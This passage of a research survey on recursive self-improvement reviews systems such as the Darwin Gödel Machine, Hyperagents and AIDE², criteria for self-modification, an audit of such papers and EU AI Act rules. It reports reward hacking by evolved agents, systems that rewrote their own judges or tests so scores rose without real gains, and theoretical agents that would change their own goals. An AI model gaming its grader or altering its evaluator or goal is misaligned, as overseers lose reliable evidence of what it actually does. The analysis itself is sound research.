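The result also depended on the language model. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained three points or more. The model often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the faulty improver was then used to write the next version. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model that writes the code never changes.

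### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil everything after it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and can return to any of them. It starts with a simple coding agent: a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. At each step, the system

1. picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants;
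2. examines the agent's failures on a coding test and writes a proposal for one new feature;
3. has the agent add the feature to its own code;
4. tests the new agent, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

Testing happens in stages to save money. Each new agent first tries 10 tasks, agents that can still edit code try 50 more, and only the most promising go on to 200.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% at the start. One run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the first agent had scored 14.2%. One would expect such a drop after picking the best of many agents on a small test, but the remaining gain is still large.

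The agents mostly improved their tools and workflows. For example, they began to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Such changes can also help other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran two *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. In the first, the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made every edit. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. This ablation matters more for recursion than the second because it suggests that better agents also made better edits.

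The second ablation removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent. It made very little progress on SWE-bench because one poor edit made later ones harder. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

If low-scoring agents can have excellent descendants, an agent's score is a poor guide to which agent the system should modify next. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by a team that included Schmidhuber, calls this the "metaproductivity–performance mismatch". It proposes judging an agent by the results of its whole *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants.

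Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the selection rule in formulas. For each agent, the program adds up the successes n_s and failures n_f of the whole clade, then draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + n_s), κ(1 + n_f)),

where κ controls how much the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw produces the next version. Agents with few results have widely spread draws, so they still get an occasional chance.

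Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its three children solved 7, 8 and 9 of 20. Agent B solved only 9, but its children solved 12, 13 and 14. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 45%, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B because B's clade (B and its children) averaged 60%, while A's averaged 45%.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* connects the rule to the Gödel machine by proving that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of every clade could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. That value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real program can only estimate it from the descendants it has tested. The theorem identifies what to estimate, but the program still has no proof that each rewrite is useful.

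The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this rule but changes the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at one task. This system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at a task the first agent failed. Liu and colleagues used it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, scored 96.9% with the same evolved harness. The Polyglot gain shows that a harness can greatly affect coding performance, but a high coding score doesn't establish that the agents had become better at rewriting themselves.

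### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on writing code, and the agents improve by editing their own code. The system relies on this overlap, because an agent that does better on the test should also be better at editing itself. Getting better at reviewing scientific papers would not help an agent edit itself in the same way. A hand-written step turns test logs into instructions for the next edit, and the agents cannot change it.

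Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this part editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* does a task, such as reviewing a paper, and the *meta agent* rewrites the code of both parts. At the start, the meta agent is given little more than the results of earlier versions, the number of steps left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

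Much remains outside its reach: the language models, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of steps and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which hyperagent to modify. That rule gives each hyperagent the weight

w = [1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid)))] × [1 / (1 + n)],

where α is its score, α_mid is the average of the top three scores and n is its number of working children. If α_mid is 0.5, a hyperagent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker but less explored option.

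In the main experiment, the system worked on two tasks at once for 100 steps. In paper review, it predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a machine learning paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a *reward function*, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns a movement. The hyperagents practised on walking forward but were tested on raising the robot's body as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. The table gives the median test score, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets where available.

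| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
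| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In paper review, the initial agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the evaluator counted them all as wrong. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and was right about 49% of them. Answering in the right format is therefore worth about half the marks, and the gap between 0.710 and 0.0 greatly exaggerates the gain in judgement. The comparison with the human-designed reviewer's 0.630 is more informative.

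The comparison with the frozen meta agent is clearer on the robot task, where the two confidence intervals don't overlap, although many of the initial agent's reward functions also failed to run. The hyperagents almost always found reward functions that made the robot jump, while rewarding height directly only makes it stand tall.

Zhang and colleagues report that the advantage over the frozen meta agent is statistically significant in both jobs (p < 0.05), but that the advantage over the hand-adapted system is not. Even the first result is near the limit of what five runs can show, because the exact form of their test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs. They must therefore have used a one-sided test or an approximation.

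### Measuring the ability to improve

A high task score doesn't reveal whether the meta agent itself got better. To measure this separately, Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent M, gave it a task agent A and let it produce k new versions. *Improvement@k*, or imp@k, is the gain of the best version over the starting one:

imp@k = max score(A′) − score(A),

where A′ ranges over the k new task agents. In practice, they picked the best version on validation tasks and measured its gain on test tasks.

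They set k to 50 and used a task that was new to the hyperagents, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The initial meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots reached 0.630. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0.0, even though they had done well on their original tasks.

The transferred hyperagents brought along both a task agent and a meta agent, so Zhang and colleagues tested the two separately.

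| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The worst run with only the meta agent did far better than the best run with neither. This is direct evidence that a system improved the part of itself that makes improvements, and that the gain carried over to a different job. The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for lessons. One entry in this memory recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and the next version corrected it. This is a modest exception to the "scientific amnesia" of other automated research systems.

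The initial grader also scored 0.0 because of formatting. There are only four possible grades, so a grader that always gave the most common one would score at least 0.25. Some of the transferred skill may therefore be knowing to check the output format first, which is a useful general habit but less impressive than 0.630 suggests.

The advantage also shrank in longer runs. After 200 steps with an editable meta agent, systems that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Experience from the earlier jobs gave the system a head start but didn't clearly improve its final performance. Zhang and colleagues found that progress levelled off within a few hundred steps, and they say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

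### AIDE²: a research agent as the thing to improve

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same approach to agents that do AI research. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, a research agent gets code, a score to raise and a fixed dollar budget. It tries one change after another, sees the score for each, and submits the solution it judges most reliable. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code.

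The evaluator grades each research agent a on T tasks by

g(a) = (1/T) Σ_t r_t(x_t),

where x_t is the solution the agent submits for task t and r_t is that solution's score on hidden data. The research agent never sees the hidden scores, so it can't optimise them directly. The outer-loop agent sees the overall grade and edits the best research agent so far. A rewrite replaces that agent only if its grade is higher. The tasks covered training models, designing methods for hard combinatorial problems and building harnesses for other agents.

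Hidden grading changed which rewrites were accepted. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores, so a system that relied on those scores would have accepted them.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer-loop agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had worked on for two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

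The best of 99 proposals can score well by luck, so Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The table includes the agent from step 47 and the final agent, from step 85.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
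| FML-Bench (research projects) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (a physics-based weather model) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-built one on the programming contests. The two tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench was about the size of the measurement error. The weather result is striking because nothing like it appeared in the selection tasks, but it rests on three runs of a single task. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change in every run, while the other two found a comparable one at most once.

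Some of the gain came from spending the budget better. The initial agent put its entire history into many of its prompts, so each step cost more than the last. The final agent used short summaries, and by the end of a run its prompts were up to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts allow more steps when the budget is in dollars. FML-Bench was the only one of the four that limited steps instead of spending, and there the final agent had no real lead over the human-built one. That fits this explanation, but the FML-Bench runs also used a different language model, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget.

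The final agent also switched between five general strategies instead of always refining its best solution. Other changes had no effect. For example, one new rule was meant to avoid solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution was chosen. They say they don't know which parts of the evolved code matter. The gains may be smaller with stronger language models. On MLE-Bench with Claude Fable 5, the final agent's score was within the measurement error of the initial agent's.

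Any system that selects for a score may favor ways to raise it without doing the job better. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with 38 tests in which agents sped up small programs for graphics chips. They counted a case as *reward hacking* if the program looked faster on its own but lost most of the gain, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The rate fell from 55% for the initial agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%, so the final agent did better by only three cases out of 38. The fall from 55% is more convincing, although it isn't known which rewrites caused it.

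### The ignition test

In the main run of AIDE², a human-built agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 99 proposed rewrites of the research agents, which ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the next program to edit, but the human-built agent remained the editor. In this respect, the run resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine with its improver held fixed.

Srikanth and colleagues argue that self-improvement can accelerate only if an improved agent is better at running the outer loop than the agent that produced it. They therefore ran what they call an *ignition test*, in which two editors, the human-built agent and the agent from step 47, each tried to improve the step-47 agent. Each editor had three runs of 50 steps.

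The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, so it may have worked faster. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

The test shows that an evolved agent can take over the outer loop without an obvious loss. There was no sign of acceleration, but three runs per editor could easily have missed a moderate effect. The step-47 agent had comfortably beaten the human-built agent on the programming contests, yet it had no clear advantage as an editor. This could be chance or another case of the mismatch between doing tasks well and producing good successors.

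### What the programs could not rewrite

None of these systems changed the weights of its language model. SEAL, by contrast, trained the weights, but with a fixed procedure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code that trains its own model, but the cost kept them from trying this. In every case, people also chose the tasks and the score. The systems differ mainly in how much of the improver they can change.

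| System | Code it can rewrite | What stays fixed, besides weights, tasks and score |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The whole improver, including how it picks among candidates | The number of rounds, and the rule that each new improver replaces the last |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | The archive, the choice of which agent to modify, and the step that writes instructions |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent | The rule for choosing agents by their clades |
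| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The archive and, in the main experiments, the choice of which hyperagent to modify |
| AIDE² | The research agent | The outer-loop agent within each run, and the rule that keeps the highest grade |

AlphaEvolve would come below all of these, because it rewrites other programs and not the one that runs its search.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator out of reach partly so that a hyperagent could not raise its score by tampering with it, much as Lenat had walled off part of EURISKO. In a side experiment, again with five runs per method, they let hyperagents rewrite the selection rule, which initially chose hyperagents at random. In every run, the system soon replaced random selection with a version of a well-known 2002 formula that favours options with high scores or few trials. The median score across papers and robots was 0.428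 with random selection, 0.491 with the rules the system wrote and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

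## Tests for telling tuning from self-modification

Hyperagents changed code that governed their own development when they replaced the rule for choosing which of them to modify next. Population-based training does something similar when it multiplies a network's learning rate by 0.8 during a run. Both fit the working definition of self-modification, although researchers usually treat population-based training as tuning. Several criteria might separate tuning from self-modification, and each has a good argument for it and at least one awkward case.

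Yampolskiy set out three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). *Self-modification* changes a program's code but need not make it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. *Self-improvement* makes a program better at its job within a fixed general design, and the gains diminish over time. *Recursive self-improvement* can replace the design itself repeatedly, and each version should be better than the original at producing the next. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give architecture search as an example of self-improvement and write that no deployed system has convincingly achieved recursive self-improvement.

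As the virus shows, a program can rewrite all of its code without learning anything. Improvement doesn't require self-modification, since DARTS can find a better network without changing its own code.

### Data, settings, weights and code

One proposed test is to look at what the system alters. A new training example usually shifts one hypothesis, while new code can affect everything the system does afterwards. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang order the possible targets by depth: prompts, then stored memories and skills, then weights, then the code of the harness. This test is easy to apply, since an engineer can list the files a system can change.

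But computers store programs as data. Suppose the compound program keeps its cut-off, 620, in a settings file. Raising it to 700 changes a setting. If the programmer had instead written "if rank > 620" in the code, raising the cut-off would change the code, with the same effect on every prediction. The programmer could also put the whole rule in a file and have a fixed interpreter read it. The program could then switch from cut-offs to bands, or to any other rule the interpreter understands, without changing its code. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Gödel, who used whole numbers to represent both data and programs.

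Neural networks also complicate the distinction, because a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. A language model does this when it reads worked examples in its prompt and answers later questions differently as a result, which is called *in-context learning*. Researchers have also trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next, to learn new tasks with fixed weights. Changes in the state do what weight changes do in ordinary training.

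Schmidhuber's self-referential networks, from 1993, alter their own weights as they run. In a 2022 version by Kazuki Irie and colleagues, a single matrix W reads an input x and produces an answer, two vectors k and q, and a number β. The network then updates itself by

W ← W + σ(β)(Wq − Wk)kᵀ,

where σ squeezes β into the range from 0 to 1. (This leaves out a step that rescales the vectors.) The update moves the network's response to k towards its present response to q. If k has length 1 and σ(β) is 0.5, the response moves halfway. The same matrix therefore determines the network's answers, how it changes, and how it will change later. Only weights change, as in ordinary training, yet this seems much closer to a self-modifying program than an agent that edits another model's training code. The update formula itself is fixed, and people choose how to train the starting matrix.

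*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) concludes that weights, memory and code don't correspond to fixed levels of evidence for recursion. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sorts components by their use. A component that serves only to produce or judge lasting changes belongs to the improvement mechanism, whatever it consists of. The reward code used to train a robot is an example, because the robot doesn't need that code to do its job.

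### Who laid out the options

In tuning, people define the options that the system chooses from. Random choices from a well-designed set often did nearly as well as a search, which shows how much that design can matter. A system that adds its own options does some of the design work itself. But as with learning algorithms and DreamCoder, it is hard to say whether an option is really new, because anything a program writes was already possible in its programming language.

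*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) makes the distinction more precise with a small experiment. A repair agent must change a program so that it computes a target function. In the smallest version, the program has four binary inputs. Two lower gates each combine a pair of inputs, and a top gate combines the two results. All three gates start as AND. The agent may change the lower gates to OR or XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1), but it may not change the top gate.

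Suppose the target is "(v₁ and v₂) or (v₃ and v₄)", which should output 1 for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0. A gate whose inputs are both 0 outputs 0 whether it is AND, OR or XOR, so the AND gate at the top also outputs 0. No search under these permissions can succeed. If the agent may change the top gate to OR, the problem becomes easy.

With eight inputs, a system allowed to change only its lowest gates can produce 81 different functions, and one allowed to change every gate can produce 2,187. Lu tried two searches that could change every gate. One went through the programs in order and needed 1,094 checks on average. The other stored inputs on which earlier programs had failed, skipped any program that would also fail on them, and needed about 10 checks. Both could reach all 2,187 functions, so storing the failures made the search faster but did not add any functions.

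At least in a setting this small, we can therefore determine whether the options have grown, but that doesn't tell us whether the system modified itself. In Lu's experiment, a person grants the wider permission, so the range of options expands without self-modification. And if a program rewrote its own search to remember failures, it would have modified itself in an obvious sense without gaining any options.

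### Changes that last

A chatbot that corrects a mistake in a draft changes only that answer, but if it also adds a rule to its standing instructions, it changes how it will write later ones. Liu, Feng and colleagues count only the second kind of change as lasting improvement. Saving the corrected draft isn't enough, because the draft has no effect on the next task. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that revises its plan during one task from one that updates its model or harness for future tasks.

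Persistence is a matter of degree, though. Chen and colleagues observe that a corrected answer lasts until the task ends, weight changes made during use may last for a session, and harness changes can accumulate indefinitely. Luo and colleagues describe a robot system, Zeva, that keeps its memory between attempts within an episode but not between episodes.

Requiring a change to outlast the current task excludes one-off corrections and very little else. Ordinary training leaves a lasting change in the weights, and nobody calls it self-modification for that reason alone. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and all but four of those systems made changes that outlasted the current task. In population-based training, a learning rate may last only until the next adjustment, although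 it shapes all of the network's later weights. A user who saves a chatbot conversation and reloads it the next day turns a temporary change into a lasting one, but the model handles the same text in the same way.

### Where the improver sits

Another approach asks whether the improver belongs to the system that it improves. *Gödel Agent* (2024) expresses this with a policy π, which is how an agent solves tasks, and an improver I, which revises the policy in response to feedback r. A hand-designed agent keeps the same policy throughout. With a fixed improver outside it, the agent follows

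π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t).

In a self-referential agent, the improver also revises itself:

(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t).

Luo and colleagues say that *Generalized Agent Iteration*, a 2026 framework by Tang and others, covers both ordinary policy improvement and recursive self-improvement. The two differ in whether the improvement mechanism is inside the agent.

This matches what most people probably mean by "self", but it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. AlphaGo did not improve itself when a second program tuned its search, unless the two programs count as one system. If the system includes all of DeepMind, ordinary engineering also counts as self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can run through a network of AI agents, people, evaluators and computers, and need not involve one AI rewriting itself. *From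 AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself.

The term's boundary also varies between studies. Of the 90 that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 52 changed part of the system that ran the loop, such as its weights, memory or harness, 25 changed a component that the system later used, and 13 improved a separate target.

Luo and colleagues have a better version of the criterion, based on which components change in response to the system's own history of revisions. If a designer rewrites an improver every week, the improver is inside the system and changes constantly, but the designer is the one learning. An improver trained by a fixed recipe on the record of its past repairs is itself learning from experience, even though the recipe is outside the system. This version doesn't require every part of the process to be open to change, a requirement that no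 system in the previous sections would have met.

### Changing the evaluator or the goal

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded refinement from open-ended self-improvement largely by whether the evaluator stays fixed. A fixed evaluator lets an outsider compare the hundredth version of a system with the first. If the evaluator changes, a rising score may only mean that the marking has become easier. *Generalized Agent Iteration* separates the question of whether the evaluator is fixed from that of where the improver is located, and ties it to whether the agent's goals can drift.

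Some evidence supports this concern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. In 14 of the 90 studies they cover, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

A system's scores can be misleading even when its graders are checked against an outside reference. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, develops new graders along with new agents and checks each new grader against fixed labels. Its proof-writing program appeared to beat a human-engineered one, but the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, its program scored 4.03 and the human-engineered one scored 4.08.

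Formal work on self-modification examines whether an agent that could change its goal would do so. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, 2011) describes the "simpleton gambit", in which an idealised agent is offered the maximum reward for ever if it becomes a program that always takes the same action. An agent whose only goal is reward accepts, because it could not earn more by continuing to choose its own actions.

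*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent would change its own goal depends on how it values its future. Suppose the compound program's goal is accuracy, and it expects to reach 0.70. It could replace this goal with one that gives every prediction a score of 1. It would then stop testing, and its accuracy would fall to 0.50.

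- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then. It compares 1 with 0.70 and makes the change.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present goal but doesn't foresee that the change will affect its behaviour. It expects 0.70 either way, so it might make the change by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present goal and foresees the effect. It compares 0.50 with 0.70 and refuses.

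Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic kind. ("Harmless" means that the agent keeps pursuing the goal it started with, which could still be a bad goal.)

The Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent because it uses its current utility function to judge every rewrite of its code. It could therefore keep one goal forever and still be the most thorough self-modifier anyone has described. Self-rewarding language models change their evaluator in every round, but they follow a fixed training recipe set by people. An editable evaluator therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for self-modification, and it matters more for whether people can still check the results.

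### Getting better at improving

The remaining criterion is whether one round of improvement makes the system better at the next round. It is the closest to Good's original idea and the hardest to test.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues, grades systems from level 1 to level 5. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. According to *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, a level 2 system looks for its own ways to improve, a level 3 system selects what experience to gather, and a level 5 system can modify the improvement mechanism itself. The Huxiu article places most current systems at level 2 or 3.

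*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that Duan and colleagues also divide level 5 into two kinds. *Structural* level 5 requires a system to change its improvement mechanism and pass the change on to later versions that use it, which can be established by reading the code. *Effective* level 5 also requires experimental evidence that the successors are better, under comparable budgets and independent assessment.

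Luo and colleagues specify what such experiments should compare. Let L be a learner, P a learning procedure and J a score on a protected test. P(L₀) is the learner that P produces from a starting learner L₀, and J(P) is short for J(P(L₀)). An improver I takes a set of failures F and produces a procedure, I(F). I₀ is the improver with its original knowledge, and I₁ is the same improver with knowledge from earlier repairs. This notation is slightly simpler than theirs.

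| Claim | Comparison | In the compound example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural improvement | J(L′) > J(L) | The program predicts toxicity better than before |
| Later-learning benefit | J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)) | A fresh program learns better with saved material A, such as old test results |
| Procedure improvement | J(P′) > J(P) | A fresh program learns better under a new rule for picking tests |
| Recursion, R1 | J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)) | Lessons from earlier repairs help the improver write better rules for new problems |
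| Recursion, R2 | J(ρ₁(F)) > max{J(I₁(F)), J(ρ₀(F))} | Those lessons also help the improver revise itself |

In R2, ρ₁ is the improver that results when I₁ revises itself using what it has learned, and ρ₀ is the result of revising the same I₁ without that knowledge. All comparisons must use the same starting learners and budgets, and the failures in F must be new to the improver.

Suppose the old improver writes rules that score 0.50 and the updated improver writes rules that score 0.60. Its self-revision scores 0.66, and the same revision without the acquired knowledge scores 0.62. R1 holds because 0.60 is greater than 0.50, and R2 holds because 0.66 is greater than both 0.60 and 0.62. The self-revision gained 0.06, but 0.02 of that would have come without the acquired knowledge, so only 0.04 counts as evidence of recursion. If the revision without the knowledge had scored 0.67, R2 would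 have failed even though the improver had got better.

A fixed random search fails both tests because each requires one score to exceed the other. The search learns nothing from earlier repairs, so I₁ and I₀ are both 0.50 in R1, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are equal in R2. It could still raise the compound program's accuracy round after round by finding better rules.

Some fairly ordinary methods may satisfy R1. For example, a Bayesian optimiser that carried its surrogate from one set of problems to another might propose better procedures because of its experience. But it could not revise itself, so it would not satisfy R2.

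Luo and colleagues found evidence for the first three claims in robotics, but no physical study that isolated a gain from recursion. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) comes closer, though in simulation. It uses the scale from *Who Improves the Robot?*, which runs from L0 (the system makes no lasting change) to L5 (an independent evaluator verifies a recursive gain). The agent reached L3 because its improvements carried over to other tasks. It also revised the instructions that guided its improvements, but repeated runs didn't establish an advantage, so L4 remained unresolved. It did not meet L5, partly for safety reasons: the robot touched the table in two held-out episodes when using harnesses produced under the revised instructions, but never with those produced under the original instructions.

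### How often studies test for recursion

Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how often researchers run the comparisons that their claims require. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, and found 173 records posted by 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 reported a working improvement loop and tested it, and 90 called their own system recursively self-improving.

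An AI assistant read each paper and proposed codes for its claims and evidence. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of them. Another coder separately classified the comparisons between improvers.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tested the final system beyond its development tasks, on a loose definition | 81 of 90 |
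| Tested it on tasks never used to select anything | 54 of 90 |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results | 20 of 90 |
| Claimed a better improver and made some related comparison | 23 of 26 |
| Claimed a better improver and compared old and new from the same start, with the same budget | 4 of 26 |

The low number in the last row matters because a system and its improver usually change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe two starting systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If researchers observe the old improver on A and the new one on B, the new one looks far better, although the two are equally good. More runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Researchers have to give both improvers the same starting system. When MetaRSI was tested this way, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

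Repeated selection can also make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts any that beats the best score so far. If the scores vary independently and only by chance, the loop will accept 4.2 changes on average. AIDE² accepted seven of 99, only about one and a half standard deviations more. Its results on separate benchmarks are therefore much better evidence of improvement than the number of accepted rewrites.

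The audit covers only papers that use a particular phrase, and it records what they report, not every experiment the researchers ran. People individually checked only a minority of the codes. In the sample they checked, 41% of studies tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 64% of the rest, so the table probably makes product testing look better than it is. The finding about improvers is based on 26 studies, and the 95% interval for the share with the right comparison is 6% to 34%. A missing comparison doesn't mean that the improver failed to improve.

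### Six systems compared

Hyperagents shows how hard the results are to classify. Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count its transfer experiment as a same-start comparison, because the task agent moved together with the meta agent. But the run that moved only the meta agent seems to meet their rule, since it used the original task agent and the same 50 steps. That would support something like R1. Luo and colleagues' definitions raise a different doubt, because under them a program that edits task skills is part of the learning procedure, and only a program that edits that procedure is an "improver". Nobody has run the R2 comparison on Hyperagents.

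How we classify SEAL and architecture search depends on the same definitions. SEAL's model learned to write better training text for itself, and Zoph and Le's controller learned to propose better networks. Each could count as an improver that got better with practice, or as a learned part of a procedure whose training rule never changed. In AIDE², the editor stayed outside the system during the main run, but the ignition test put an evolved agent in that role.

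In the table, "disputed" marks cells where the answer depends on such definitions or on where one draws the system's boundary.

| System | What changes | Who set the options | Lasting change | Improver inside | Changes its evaluator | Better at later improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Labelled data, then weights | People | Yes | Disputed: the model scores examples by a fixed rule | No | Not shown |
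| Architecture search | Network design and controller weights | People | Yes | Disputed: the controller is separate from the networks | No | Disputed |
| DiscoRL | Learning rule | Disputed: people set the framework, but not the meaning of the predictions | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| SEAL | Training text and weights | Disputed: people set the format, and the model writes the text | Yes, with some forgetting | Disputed | No | Disputed |
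| Hyperagents | Code of the task and meta agents | Mostly open, within a programming language | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed: R1 plausible, R2 untested |
| AIDE² | Research agent's code | Mostly open, within a programming language | Yes | Disputed: outside in the main run | No | Inconclusive |

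## Where laws and company policies draw the line

Regulators of AI products have to decide when an updated system counts as a new one. Under rules in the European Union and the United States, they can do this without deciding whether the system modified itself. Both sets of rules allow changes that the maker described and tested in advance. The companies that build the most advanced models set a different kind of threshold for AI that does AI research, based on how capable it is or how much it speeds up progress.

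### Planned changes and new systems

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone uses, the provider does the assessment itself.

A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23), which a SysArt guide reproduces almost word for word, defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale or into use. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes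 that may affect compliance.

Under Article 43(4), when a system keeps learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to anyone. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) applies these rules from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already had their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

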